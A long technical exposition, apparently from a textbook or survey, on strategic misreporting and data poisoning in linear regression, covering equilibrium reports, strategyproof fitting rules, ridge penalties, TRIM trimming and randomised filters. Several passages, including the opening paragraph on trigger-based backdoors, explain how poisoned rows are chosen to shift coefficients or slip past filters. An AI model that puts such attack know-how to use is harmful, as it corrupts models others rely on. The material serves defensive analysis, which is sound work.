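*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) studies backdoors that use a larger share of the training data. It explicitly derives the change in the linear regression coefficients, starting from a model fitted to the poisoned rows without the trigger feature. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the predicted coefficients almost perfectly matched those of a model trained from scratch. As the share of poisoned images grew, the attack's success rate gradually rose and accuracy on clean images gradually fell.

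## Contributors who each misreport their own values

In the reporting game, contributors can falsify only their own training responses, and only before the fit.

In Hossain and Shah's version, contributor *i* has features xᵢ and a true value yᵢ between 0 and 1, reports any value ỹᵢ in that range, and wants the fitted value ŷᵢ = θᵀxᵢ to be close to yᵢ. Lying costs nothing, so the limits of the range do the work that the modification cost λ did in earlier games. The learner minimises

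Σᵢ|ỹᵢ − θᵀxᵢ|ᵖ + R(θ),

where the power *p* is greater than 1 and R is a convex penalty. With p = 2 and R(θ) = μ‖θ‖², this is ridge regression. Hossain and Shah also count the lasso as a member of the family, although their proofs assume a differentiable penalty and the lasso's has kinks.

### The best report

Under ridge regression, the fitted values are linear in the reports:

ŷ = Hỹ, where H = X(XᵀX + μI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

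The diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ is the rise in contributor *i*'s fitted value when their report rises by 1. It is positive unless all the contributor's features are zero. The contributor can therefore make the fit exact by reporting

ỹᵢ = (yᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Hᵢⱼỹⱼ)/Hᵢᵢ,

provided that this number lies between 0 and 1. If it lies outside the range, the best report is the nearer end. Other powers and penalties give no such formula, but Hossain and Shah prove that the fitted value still rises continuously with the contributor's own report, which leads to the same rule.

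At a Nash equilibrium, therefore, each strategic contributor's fitted value is exactly right, or it is too high and they already report 0, or it is too low and they already report 1.

In the three-shop example with a ridge penalty of 2, suppose managers can report any demand from 0 to 10. The middle shop needs 5, but honest reports give it a forecast of 3.5. Its entry Hᵢᵢ is 4/16, so the manager would have to raise the report by 6, to 11, to close the gap of 1.5, and instead reports the maximum of 10. Once all three managers respond to one another, the reports end up at the limits of the allowed range.

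| Shop | True demand | Forecast if all are honest | Report at equilibrium | Forecast at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 1.75 | 10 | 1.875 |
| Middle | 5 | 3.5 | 10 | 3.75 |
| Large | 5 | 5.25 | 0 | 5.625 |

The two smaller shops gain a little. The largest shop ends up with a worse forecast than it would under honest reporting, even though its manager understates demand as far as the rules allow.

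### Why there is an equilibrium and only one fitted model

Hossain and Shah use Brouwer's theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists in which nobody randomises. The theorem states that any continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself leaves some point unchanged. Here the set contains every possible list of the *m* strategic contributors' reports, with each report between 0 and 1. The function replaces each report with that contributor's best response to the others. It is continuous because each best response is unique and the fitted values vary continuously with the reports. A list of reports that the function leaves unchanged is an equilibrium.

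To see why all equilibria give the same model, suppose two equilibria gave different models, with reports ỹ and ỹ′ and fitted values ŷ and ŷ′. Take a strategic contributor whose fitted value is higher in the first equilibrium.

- If ŷᵢ is above the true value, the contributor reports 0 in the first equilibrium.
- If not, ŷ′ᵢ is below the true value, so the contributor reports 1 in the second.

Either way, the contributor's report is no higher in the first equilibrium than in the second. The product (ỹᵢ − ỹ′ᵢ)(ŷᵢ − ŷ′ᵢ) is therefore never positive, and it is zero for honest contributors, because their reports do not change.

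But each model is the only minimiser of the learner's cost for its own reports. The cost of each model on its own reports, summed over the two, must then be lower than the sum after swapping the models. For ridge regression, the penalties and the squared terms cancel from this inequality, which leaves

Σᵢ(ỹᵢ − ỹ′ᵢ)(ŷᵢ − ŷ′ᵢ) > 0.

This contradicts the previous paragraph. For other powers, Hossain and Shah reach the same contradiction through an inequality for convex functions.

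The reports themselves can differ between equilibria. If the true values lie exactly on a line and the learner uses least squares without a penalty, any set of reports that produces that line is an equilibrium, because every contributor gets the fit they want.

Unlike the simultaneous game between a learner and an attacker, this game needs no minimum penalty for its equilibrium to be unique. Uniqueness does depend on the fitting method. Hossain and Shah give an example of a linear rule that does not come from least squares, in which two contributors with true values of 0 have one equilibrium where both outcomes are 0 and another where both are −0.2.

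### Two contributors and an average

The simplest regression has no features and fits only a constant, which least squares sets to the average of the reports. Hossain and Shah give an example with two contributors whose true values are 0.4 and 0.5. If both report honestly, the average is 0.45, which is too high for the first and too low for the second.

Suppose they take turns. The first contributor lowers their report to 0.3, which brings the average to 0.4. The second replies with 0.7, which raises it to 0.5. The next reports are 0.1 and 0.9. To return the average to 0.4, the first contributor would now need to report −0.1, but they can only go down to 0, and the second replies with 1. The average is then 0.5, which satisfies the second contributor, and the first cannot report anything lower.

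The example changes if contributors may report only 0, 1 or the truth. Honesty is then an equilibrium, because a report of 0 from the first contributor would lower the average to 0.25, which is further from their true value of 0.4 than the honest average of 0.45. Small lies start the escalation, so excluding them from the model gives the wrong equilibrium.

Renault and Trannoy had already shown that, when *n* reports are averaged, the equilibrium average is the median of the *n* true values and the fixed numbers 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. For the two contributors, that is the median of 0.4, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which is 0.5.

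### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the largest possible ratio of the squared error at equilibrium to the squared error of ordinary least squares on the true values, which is the lowest attainable. Hossain and Shah show that when the estimate is an average, this ratio grows in proportion to *n*, even if only one contributor is strategic.

If nine contributors have a true value of 1 and a tenth has a true value of 0.9, the average of their honest reports is 0.99. The tenth can lower the average to 0.9 by reporting 0. This increases the total squared error tenfold, from 0.009 to 0.09.

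With features, the ratio has no upper limit. Hossain and Shah place four contributors at x = 0, (1 − ε)/2, (1 + ε)/2 and 1, where ε is small, and the learner fits a line by least squares. At the equilibrium, they report 0, 1, 0 and 1. The outer two contributors' true values are 0 and 1, and the inner two's true values lie on the fitted line. The inner two therefore have no reason to change their reports, and the outer two can't bring the line closer to their true values because they already report the limits of the range.

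The inner points lie so close to the centre that they have almost no influence on the slope. Their owners need enormous lies to correct tiny errors, and these lies tilt the line away from the outer points. If a contributor at the end misses by *r* at equilibrium, the total squared error there is 2r². With honest reports it is 2r²ε²/(1 + ε²), so the ratio is

1 + 1/ε².

| ε | Squared error with honest reports | Squared error at equilibrium | Ratio |
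|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.18 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.000059 | 0.0059 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000000051 | 0.000051 | 10,001 |

As ε shrinks, the equilibrium error falls roughly like ε²/2 and the honest error like ε⁴/2, so their ratio grows without bound even though both errors approach zero. This rules out any general guarantee relative to honest least squares, but the models in the example are very accurate.

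Hossain and Shah prove that the ratio is also unbounded for regression with a penalty, once the penalty's weight is large enough. This results mainly from the penalty rather than from misreporting. If the true values lie exactly on a line that the penalty discourages, least squares has no error, but a heavily penalised fit misses the line whatever the contributors report. They leave open whether a small penalty could keep the ratio finite.

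With ridge regression, the ratio can be infinite for every positive μ. In a simple example, contributors at x = 0, ½ and 1 have true values 0, ½ and 1, and the learner penalises only the slope. The penalty makes the line too flat, so it passes above the first point, through the second and below the third. The first contributor wants a lower fitted value but already reports 0, the minimum allowed, and the third wants a higher one but already reports 1, the maximum. All three therefore report honestly, yet the error is positive. Least squares would fit the points exactly, so the ratio is infinite. It is still infinite if the penalty also covers the intercept, because no permitted reports then produce the true line.

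The standard of comparison causes this by attributing error from shrinkage, as well as error from misreporting, to the equilibrium. Comparing the equilibrium with the same ridge fit on honest data would isolate the effect of misreporting, which can raise or lower the error. In the three-shop example, the squared error falls from 3.875 with honest reports to 3.22 at equilibrium, because the inflated reports undo part of the shrinkage.

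### Computing the equilibrium

A computer can search for the equilibrium by assigning one of the three states to each strategic contributor and checking whether the result is consistent. With *m* strategic contributors there are 3ᵐ assignments, or about 3.5 billion for 20 people. Hossain and Shah describe this as a search over reports of 0, 1 or the true value, but that search can miss the equilibrium. If three contributors with true values 0, 0.4 and 1 face an average, the equilibrium reports are 0, 0.2 and 1. The middle contributor is satisfied because the average is 0.4, but their report is not truthful. The search therefore has to solve for the reports of satisfied contributors.

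In their experiments, Hossain and Shah let contributors take turns playing their best responses. When the estimate is an average of the reports, some sequence of turns always reaches an equilibrium in finitely many steps. For least squares with features, the process may never finish. In the four-point example with ε = 0.1, if everyone starts by reporting honestly, the inner two reports move towards 1 and 0, but each move closes only about 4% of the remaining gap. The reports come within 0.01 of those values after roughly 100 moves but never reach them.

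Squared loss allows a quicker method, which works with or without a ridge penalty. Consider the function

½ỹᵀHỹ − yᵀỹ

over all reports between 0 and 1, with the reports of honest contributors held at their true values. Its gradient is Hỹ − y, the difference between the fitted and the true values. At a minimum, a report can be interior only if its fitted value is exact, it is 0 if the fitted value is too high, and it is 1 if the fitted value is too low. Those are the three equilibrium states. The function is convex, because H has no negative eigenvalue, so a standard quadratic solver finds the equilibrium in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of contributors. Taking turns amounts to minimising the same function one report at a time.

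### What the experiments found

Hossain and Shah ran 1,000 random data sets for each setting. The default setting had 100 contributors, all strategic, with six features and squared loss. They also used two house-price data sets of about 2,000 and 400 records. They measured the average ratio of the error at equilibrium to the error of least squares on honest reports, which is a better guide to ordinary data than the worst-case ratio.

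The ratio fell quickly as the number of contributors grew and rose with the number of features. It also rose steadily with the power *p*, which surprised Hossain and Shah. They had expected a trade-off, because powers below 2 are harder to manipulate but do not minimise squared error. On one of the housing data sets, the mean squared error rose by 27% when 10% of the contributors were strategic and doubled when all of them were. The effect was smaller on the other data set.

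All these experiments set the penalty to zero, so they test least squares and related methods but not ridge regression. They also assume that contributors reach the equilibrium, which requires each contributor to know or gradually learn what the others report.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people respond at least partly to the incentive to misreport. In *Strategic behavior in regressions*, Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2012) asked participants to report private values to an authority that fitted a line to the reports. Participants misreported more under least squares than under the resistant line, a method that gives them no reason to lie. They also earned significantly less under least squares.

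### Rules that make honesty the best report

A fitting rule is strategyproof if no contributor can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Dekel and colleagues showed that least absolute deviations, which minimises Σ|ỹᵢ − θᵀxᵢ|, is strategyproof when each contributor cares about a single point and the rule breaks ties in a fixed way.

To see why it works, fix everybody else's reports. Let G(t) be the lowest cost that the learner can achieve on the other contributors with a model that predicts *t* at contributor *i*'s point. G is convex, and the learner picks the *t* that minimises

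G(t) + |ỹᵢ − t|.

The second term pulls the prediction towards the report with the same strength from any distance. The prediction can therefore match the report only where the slope of G lies between −1 and 1, an interval from some ℓ to some h. If the report is outside this interval, the prediction stops at the nearer end. A contributor who tells the truth therefore gets either an exact prediction or the closest one available. With squared loss, the pull grows with distance, so exaggeration always moves the prediction further.

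Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) prove in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* that, under every strategyproof rule, each contributor's fitted value is the median of their own report and two bounds that depend only on the features and the other reports.

They also show that contributors still cannot gain by misreporting under least absolute deviations if the learner adds a convex penalty or gives the contributors different weights, as long as the weights do not depend on the reports. A learner can thus keep the ridge penalty μ‖θ‖² and change only the loss, from squared to absolute error. Even a group of contributors cannot change its reports so that one member gains and no member loses.

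Another method, the resistant line, splits the contributors into left and right groups by the value of a single feature and picks the line for which the median residual in each group is zero. Two different lines cross at most once, so if a lie changes the line, the predictions in at least one group all move in the same direction, say upwards. The median residual in that group can stay at zero only if someone whose true value was on or below the old line has lied, and that person's prediction has moved further from their true value. Chen and colleagues extend the method to two or more features, but they do not know whether it is then always possible to form suitable groups that each contain a fixed share of the contributors.

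An earlier paper by Perote and Perote-Peña claimed that a broader family of median-based lines was strategyproof, but Chen and colleagues found counterexamples. In one, a contributor with a true value of 3 reports 1.8, which raises their fitted value from 1 to 1.8, closer to the true value.

### What honesty costs in squared error

A rule that ignores all reports is also strategyproof, so accuracy matters too. Chen and colleagues prove that with four or more contributors, no strategyproof rule can guarantee less than twice the squared error of least squares for every set of features. The best bound they prove for plain least absolute deviations is *n* times the squared error of least squares, where *n* is the number of contributors.

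The factor can be that large. Suppose ten small shops of size 1 have true values of 0, one large shop of size 9 has a true value of 9, and the model predicts θ times a shop's size. For θ between 0 and 1, the sum of absolute errors is 10θ + 9(1 − θ), which is lowest at θ = 0. The sum of squared errors is then 81, compared with 8.9 for least squares.

Huang and colleagues closed the gap between 2 and *n* in September 2026. Their rule multiplies each absolute error by the square root of the point's leverage. Leverage measures how strongly the model can move the prediction at that point, and for μ = 0 it is the diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ. In the shop example the weights are in the ratio 1 to 9, so the learner minimises 10θ + 81(1 − θ) and chooses θ = 1. The squared error is 10, only 12% above that of least squares.

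In general, their rule has at most d + 1 times the squared error of least squares, where *d* is the number of coefficients. The proof splits the residuals into two perpendicular parts. No linear model can change the first part, and its squared length is at most the least-squares error. The length of the second part is at most the weighted sum of absolute errors, which the rule minimises. For the least-squares model, this sum is at most √d times the length of the residual vector. Adding the bounds on the two squared lengths gives the factor d + 1. The guarantee also holds if the learner restricts θ to a convex set, such as all vectors up to a certain length, and compares the result with the best model in that set.

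No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a factor below *d* + 1 for every data set, but a randomised rule sometimes can. For a constant model, the learner can return the average with probability one half and otherwise a randomly chosen report. A lie that brings the average closer to a contributor's true value helps them if the learner returns the average, but the chance that the learner picks their false report hurts them at least as much on average. Contributors who care about their expected absolute error therefore do best to report honestly, and the factor falls from 2 to 1.5. Huang and colleagues extend the idea to *d* coefficients and keep the factor below 2. They also prove that no randomised strategyproof rule improves on *d* + 1 when contributors care about expected squared error.

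### Every equilibrium matches a strategyproof rule

Hossain and Shah show that each method in their family, whatever its power and penalty, has a corresponding strategyproof rule. Given the true values, this rule returns the model that the original method would produce at equilibrium when contributors may misreport their values.

The rule takes the values that contributors say are their true ones, computes the equilibrium reports for those values, and fits the model to those reports. If contributor *i*'s report in the original game moved from 0 to 1 while everyone else readjusted, contributor *i*'s fitted value would cover some interval. Under the new rule, a truthful contributor *i* gets the point in that interval closest to their true value, so lying cannot improve their result. For an average, the rule is the median formula with the fixed numbers 0, 1/n and so on.

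Such a rule means contributors no longer have to work out how to misreport, but it is no more accurate than the equilibrium it reproduces. In the four-point example with ε = 0.1, the rule derived from least squares has 101 times the lowest possible squared error. Least absolute deviations, applied to the same true values, fits the line through the first and last points and has a squared error only 1% above the minimum. A learner who wants honest data therefore does better to choose a rule for its accuracy than to start from ridge regression and convert it.

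### How a contributor differs from a saboteur

A hostile attacker on the response values keeps distorting them until the budget or the permitted range runs out, whereas a self-interested contributor stops as soon as their own prediction is right. In the example with ten contributors and an average, suppose the tenth true value is 0.985 instead of 0.9. The contributor reports 0.85, which brings the average to 0.985 and the total squared error to 0.002. A saboteur in the same position would report 0 and cause an error of 0.097.

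A self-interested contributor and a saboteur can submit the same report. With a true value of 0.9, the self-interested contributor reports 0, as the saboteur would, so the learner cannot tell them apart from their reports. Using the median instead of the average removes the self-interested contributor's reason to lie. The saboteur's aim stays the same, although in this example the saboteur's report of 0 would leave the median at 1.

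Strategyproofness also depends on what contributors can do. Chen and colleagues note that least absolute deviations is no longer strategyproof when one contributor controls several points. *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces* (2020) adds that a regression rule by Dekel and colleagues stops being strategyproof if contributors can submit copies of their data, as do the resistant rules for several features if contributors can withhold some of it. Commercial data suppliers often gain from both copying and withholding data.

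In *Linear Regression as a Non-Cooperative Game*, contributors instead add random noise to protect their privacy, and weigh this against a less accurate model. They have no preferred prediction, so their noise makes the estimate less precise without pulling it in a chosen direction. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) considers contributors who collect data at a cost and a broker who sells the data to buyers. Its payment scheme has an equilibrium in which the two contributors with the lowest costs collect all the data and report it truthfully. The scheme assumes that the broker knows these costs, and it applies only to estimating a mean.

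*Strategic Facility Location with Limited Liars* (2026) studies clients who misreport their locations to influence where a shared facility is built. This game can have several equilibria. With 100 clients, the best one is at most about 4% worse than the optimum, so an organiser gains by steering the clients towards it. In Hossain and Shah's regression game, all equilibria give the same model, so steering the contributors between them would not change the result.

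In *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026), a single user reports an entire data set to a learner whose goals differ from the user's. The learner infers what the true data probably are, given that the user chose to send this report, and then picks the model that best serves its own goals.

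## Penalty strength and data filtering as defences

A learner that suspects some training data are false can keep using ridge regression but raise the penalty μ, which reduces the data's influence on the coefficients, or discard rows that look suspicious. Both defences are moves in a game, because an attacker who expects them will choose different false data. Unless stated otherwise, the attacker here changes or adds training rows before the fit and does not alter the inputs to the fitted model.

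### How far a penalty limits the attacker

As the closed form for poisoned data showed, changing the training responses by a vector of length ε moves the ridge coefficient along a direction with singular value σ by at most εσ/(σ² + μ). The whole coefficient vector therefore moves by at most

ε · max σ/(σ² + μ),

where the maximum runs over the singular values. Since (σ − √μ)² is never negative, σ² + μ is at least 2σ√μ, so the shift is also at most

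ε/(2√μ).

The second bound holds for any features, and the learner must quadruple the penalty to halve it. The attacker can reach the bound only if the data have a direction in which σ equals √μ.

A similar bound applies when an attacker adds one row with features x and response y. The coefficients move by at most |y − θ₀ᵀx|/(2√μ), where θ₀ is the model fitted without that row. This follows from the rank-one update, because A⁻¹x has length at most √(h/μ) and √h/(1 + h) never exceeds one half.

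The penalty also shrinks the honest part of each coefficient to σ²/(σ² + μ) of its least-squares value. This factor is σ times the attacker's gain, σ/(σ² + μ), so raising μ reduces both in the same proportion. The table shows this for a weak direction with σ = 0.1 and a true coefficient of 1. The last two columns give the largest coefficient error an attacker can cause with each budget.

| Ridge penalty μ | Shift per unit of ε | Share of the true coefficient kept | Largest error, ε = 0.5 | Largest error, ε = 0.05 |
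|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 50% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.099 | 1% | 1.04 | 0.995 |

The penalty helps against the strong attacker but does more harm than the weak attacker does. If ridge regression keeps a share *k* of a true coefficient *c*, the largest error is (1 − k)c + kε/σ. This is linear in *k*, so the best choice is either *k* = 0 or *k* = 1. The learner should ignore the feature (*k* = 0) if the attacker can move the least-squares coefficient by more than its true size, and use no penalty (*k* = 1) otherwise. In the table, the switch comes at ε = 0.1.

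A moderate penalty makes sense when the same μ must apply to several directions. Suppose the data have a second direction with σ = 1, both true coefficients are 1, the honest responses contain no noise, and the attacker can divide ε = 0.5 between the two directions.

| Ridge penalty μ | Largest squared error in the coefficients |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.87 |
| 0.33 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 1.56 |
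| So large that θ = 0 | 2 |

The best penalty, about a third, almost eliminates the weak direction and keeps three quarters of the strong coefficient.

These bounds concern the coefficients, and a penalty protects many predictions much less. If the learner applies the model to the training inputs, the attacker can shift the predictions by a vector of length up to εσ²/(σ² + μ), which is 99% of ε when σ = 10 and μ = 1. The penalty mainly protects predictions for inputs that lie far out in directions where the training data hardly vary.

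### Retuning the penalty on trusted data

The learner can fix μ in advance or choose it after receiving data that may contain false rows. To choose it well after seeing the data, the learner needs some records that the attacker cannot have tampered with. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't provide them, because it measures error on parts of the same contaminated data, so a model can score better by fitting the false rows.

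In the three-shop example, suppose again that the attacker can either add 1, 2 and 3 to the demands or subtract the same amounts. The learner now has trusted records, so it can measure the squared error on the honest demands. Each cell gives the slope, then this error.

| Ridge penalty | No attack | Attacker adds | Attacker subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0 | 2; 3 | 3; 17 | 1; 17 |
| μ = 2 | 1.75; 3.9 | 2.63; 8.5 | 0.88; 20.7 |
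| μ = 7 | 1.33; 9.2 | 2; 3 | 0.67; 27.9 |
| Retuned on trusted records | 2; 3 (μ = 0) | 2; 3 (μ = 7) | 1; 17 (μ = 0) |

Retuning the penalty undoes the attack that inflates the slope but does nothing against the attack that deflates it, because a ridge penalty can only shrink the slope. An attacker who expected the learner to retune would deflate the slope, and the error would be 17, the same as with no penalty.

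In models with many features, false points often inflate the coefficients, which leaves more for retuning the penalty to correct. Earlier research missed this because it kept the penalty fixed however many false points the attacker used. Xiao and colleagues (2015), for example, concluded that linear classifiers were very vulnerable with any of three common penalties. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) argued in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* that this was too pessimistic. They developed the argument in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) and *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023).

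All three papers study classifiers, mainly logistic regression with a ridge penalty. In the 2020 experiments, the classifiers separated pairs of image types, such as handwritten zeros from eights or dogs from fish. Each classifier had 512 training images, and the learner used another 171 trusted images to choose the penalty. The attacker could replace up to 85 of the training images. The attacker knew everything, including the trusted images, and adjusted the features of the false points to maximise the classifier's error on those images. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared four ways of setting the penalty, averaging over ten random splits of the data.

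| Penalty | No attack | Growing share of false points |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, very small | Accurate | Error rises sharply |
| Fixed at the best value for clean data | Accurate | Error rises sharply |
| Fixed, very large | Clearly less accurate | Error hardly rises |
| Retuned on trusted images | Accurate | Error rises moderately, then levels off |

The retuned penalty grew with the share of false points. The researchers also tested a neural network with about 266,000 parameters on the dog and fish data. With a very small fixed penalty, its error reached 12% when false points made up 16.6% of the training set. With retuned penalties, the error stopped rising once that share reached about 10%.

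The 2023 study used 5,000 training images per task and let the attacker replace up to 35% of them. The penalty again rose at first but then levelled off, so it offset the false points only up to a limit. A lasso penalty gave similar protection. The main tests used 500 or 1,000 trusted images. With a retuned ridge penalty, a larger trusted set lowered the error when the classifier separated aeroplanes from frogs, but raised it for digits and clothing. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues explain that the attacker also benefits from a larger trusted set. False points designed around a few trusted images may do less damage on new ones.

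The order of moves is slightly unclear in the three papers. In their formula, the learner moves first, choosing the penalty that minimises the greatest error false points could then cause. But a learner that retunes the penalty on data it has already received moves second. Because one side's loss is the other's gain in this game, each side does at least as well moving second as moving first. The algorithm follows neither order, because it adjusts the false points and the penalty together in small steps. It may also stop at a local solution, so a stronger attack on the retuned classifiers may exist.

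It is uncertain how far the results carry over to ridge regression. For given features, the pull of a single misclassified point on the model is bounded under logistic loss, but under squared loss the pull grows with the error. A false response far from the true one can therefore do more damage in regression. It would also be useful to compare the results with a classifier fitted to the trusted images alone, since 500 clean images may be enough to tell a zero from an eight. Retuning the penalty has a clearer advantage when trusted data are scarce. For example, fifty trusted sales are too few to fit a house-price model with 275 features, but they can help to choose one penalty.

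### Discarding the rows that fit worst

Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence called TRIM along with their 2018 attacks on regression. It assumes that the learner knows the number *n* of clean rows, though not which rows they are. TRIM starts from *n* randomly chosen rows and repeats two steps:

1. Fit the regression to the chosen rows.
2. Choose the *n* rows in the whole data set with the smallest errors under that model.

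Neither step can raise the regularised error on the chosen rows, and there are only finitely many ways to choose them, so the procedure must stop. In the experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most. But it may stop at a local minimum, and finding the best set of rows is hard in general.

The researchers prove a guarantee for the best set. Let α be the ratio of false rows to clean ones, and let L be the average squared error, plus the penalty term, of the model fitted to the clean rows alone. The best trimmed model then has an average squared error of at most

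L/(1 − α)

on some set of (1 − α)n clean rows. With α = 0.2, that is 1.25L. The proof is short. The *n* clean rows are one permitted choice, so the best choice has a total error of at most nL. At least (1 − α)n of the chosen rows are clean, and dividing nL by that number gives the bound.

The guarantee does not cover the clean rows that the best trimmed model leaves out. For example, a learner might predict how far a shop's demand lies above or below a standard figure, using one feature that is 1 for airport shops and 0 for all others. Eight ordinary shops have a demand value of 0, and two airport shops have values of 0.9 and 1.1. Fitting these ten honest shops gives a coefficient of 1 and an average squared error of 0.002. An attacker then adds two false airport shops, both with a value of −1. If the learner keeps the ten of the twelve rows that fit best, it drops the two real airport shops,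 because a coefficient of −1 fits the other ten rows perfectly. The guarantee holds, since the error on the eight remaining honest rows is zero. But the average squared error over all ten honest shops is 0.80, about 400 times what it was before the attack.

TRIM's result also depends on the rows it starts with. If it starts with the ten honest rows, it fits a coefficient of 1, keeps the same rows and stops. If it starts with the eight ordinary shops and the two false ones, it stops with a coefficient of −1.

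In the original experiments TRIM did very well. On the data about houses, loans and warfarin doses, its error stayed within 1% of the error of a model fitted to clean data, for both ridge regression and the lasso, except that on the house data the lasso came out 6% better than the clean model. It took about 0.02 seconds. Three older defences did much worse against the attack on ridge regression with the house data:

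- Huber regression counts large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square. It more than tripled the error of the undefended model.
- RANSAC fits models to random subsets and looks for one with few outliers. It reduced the error, but only to 4.66 times that of the clean model.
- RONI rejects points that seem to make predictions worse. It raised the error by 18%.

Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, found a flaw in these tests. The published code listed the clean rows first, and TRIM began with the first *n* rows, so it started from exactly the clean data. When they shuffled the rows, the results were much less consistent. They also tested their own method, which weights every row and does not need the number of false rows. It uses the distances between neighbouring points to estimate how many dimensions the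 data occupy around each row, and gives less weight to rows whose estimate differs from that of their neighbours.

The table shows the change in average squared error relative to undefended ridge regression, for the stronger of the two attacks. False rows made up at most 20% of the training data.

| Data | Features | TRIM | Weighting by local dimension | RANSAC | Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
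| House prices | 274 | −38% | −67% | +53% | +100% |
| Loans | 88 | −2% | −12% | +33% | +22% |
| Simulated radio traffic | 111 | +32% | 0% | +20% | +29% |
| Simulated power grid | 12 | −7% | −3% | −6% | −7% |
| Computer hardware | 6 | −86% | −76% | −70% | −36% |

TRIM still helped on four of the five data sets. RANSAC and Huber regression helped only where there were few features. The direction of each change is more reliable than its size. Weerasinghe and colleagues write that this attack raised the error of undefended ridge regression by 25.6% on the house data, but removing the attack entirely would then lower the error by only about 20%, far less than the 67% reduction in the table. They may have meant a 25.6-fold increase.

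A stronger penalty can also interfere with filtering. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues cite experiments by Koh and colleagues on a linear classifier in which a larger penalty sometimes made outlier detectors less effective. The same could happen with TRIM, because a stronger penalty increases the errors on clean rows, which makes poisoned rows stand out less. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues found that existing defences for regression are weaker against attackers who account for the risk of detection.

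### Why a fixed cut-off is not an equilibrium

Another kind of filter removes every point too far from the centre of the data. Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the choice of cut-off as a simultaneous game. The attacker chooses how far from the centre of the honest data to place a fixed number of false points. A more distant point does more damage if it passes the filter. The defender chooses the cut-off, and a tighter one removes more honest points. The game is zero-sum, so the accuracy the defender loses by removing honest points counts as a gain for the attacker.

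The attacker places false points just inside whatever cut-off the defender chooses, and the defender responds by moving the cut-off just inside those points. This continues inwards until the harm from losing more honest data would outweigh the benefit of removing the false points. The defender then does better with no filter, and the attacker moves back out to the edge. Ou and Samavi conclude that the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies (fixed choices without randomisation), except in a rare borderline case. Their argument also assumes that filtering out the most distant false points is worthwhile. If honest data were too valuable for that, the defender's equilibrium choice would be to use no filter.

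Randomising the filter's cut-off ends the cycle in which the attacker and defender keep adjusting to each other. In this invented example, false points far from the centre cause a loss of 10 and nearer ones a loss of 4. A tight filter stops only the far points, and it adds 3 to the defender's loss by removing honest data. The table shows the defender's total loss.

| | False points far out | False points near |
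|---|---|---|
| Loose filter | 10 | 4 |
| Tight filter | 3 | 7 |

A defender whose fixed choice the attacker can predict loses at least 7. The defender can do better by choosing at random, using the loose filter with probability 0.4 and the tight one with probability 0.6. Far points then survive 40% of the time and cause an average loss of 4, the same as near points, so the attacker gains nothing by preferring either. The total is 5.8 after adding the average loss of honest data, 1.8. This holds even if the attacker knows the probabilities, but not if the attacker knows which filter the defender has drawn.

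The same balance holds with more cut-offs. At equilibrium, the damage from a false point multiplied by its chance of surviving the filter is equal at every cut-off the defender uses. Ou and Samavi use this condition in an algorithm that computes the probability of using each cut-off in a given set, then adjusts the cut-offs to lower the defender's loss.

The researchers tested the method on the Spambase emails with a support vector machine, another type of linear classifier, and let the attacker control 20% of the training data. When the defender chose between two cut-offs with nearly equal probability, removing either 5.8% or 15.7% of the points, the classifier was 85.6% accurate. With three cut-offs it was 86.1% accurate, and adding more brought no clear improvement. Both accuracies were higher than with any fixed cut-off that the attacker knew. The algorithm first needs measurements of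 how much damage attacks and filters do at each fixed cut-off, which a defender without clean data could not take. The paper also tests the method on only one data set.

Removing rows whose features are far from the centre is not enough to protect regression, because a poisoned row can have ordinary features and a false response. TRIM filters rows by prediction error, which takes the response into account, but those errors depend on a model that the poisoned rows have already influenced.

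### Repeated rounds and costly defences

Many organisations collect data continually, so attacker and collector meet repeatedly. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) models this as a repeated game in which the attacker knows where the collector trimmed in the previous round. Each side can play gently or hard. A gentle attacker submits only mildly false values, and a gentle collector trims only extreme values.

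Unlike Ou and Samavi, they do not count honest data lost to trimming as a gain for the attacker, so both sides can benefit from restraint. The table uses invented numbers that follow their ordering. Each cell gives the collector's loss, then the attacker's gain.

| | Gentle attacker | Hard attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle collector | 3, 2 | 11, 10 |
| Hard collector | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |

In a single round, the only pure equilibrium is for both sides to play hard, although both would do better if both were gentle. Repetition can change this, because the collector can answer a hard attack by trimming hard in later rounds. If it would do so for ever, a hard attack earns 10 once and nothing afterwards, while a gentle attacker earns 2 in every round. If another round follows with probability *q*, the gentle attacker expects 2/(1 − *q*) in total, which is at least 10 when *q* is 0.8 or more. The threat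 fails if both sides know which round is last, because the collector cannot punish an attack made in that round. Both sides therefore play hard in it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. One of the strategies that Fu and colleagues derive is named after tit-for-tat, the rule of starting gently and then copying the other side's last move.

This kind of truce requires the collector to recognise a hard attack afterwards, so the model assumes a public standard of data quality. The attacker must also want to keep submitting data. A store manager who pads every weekly request might accept such limits, but a saboteur who needs to succeed only once would not, nor would anyone who can return under a new name.

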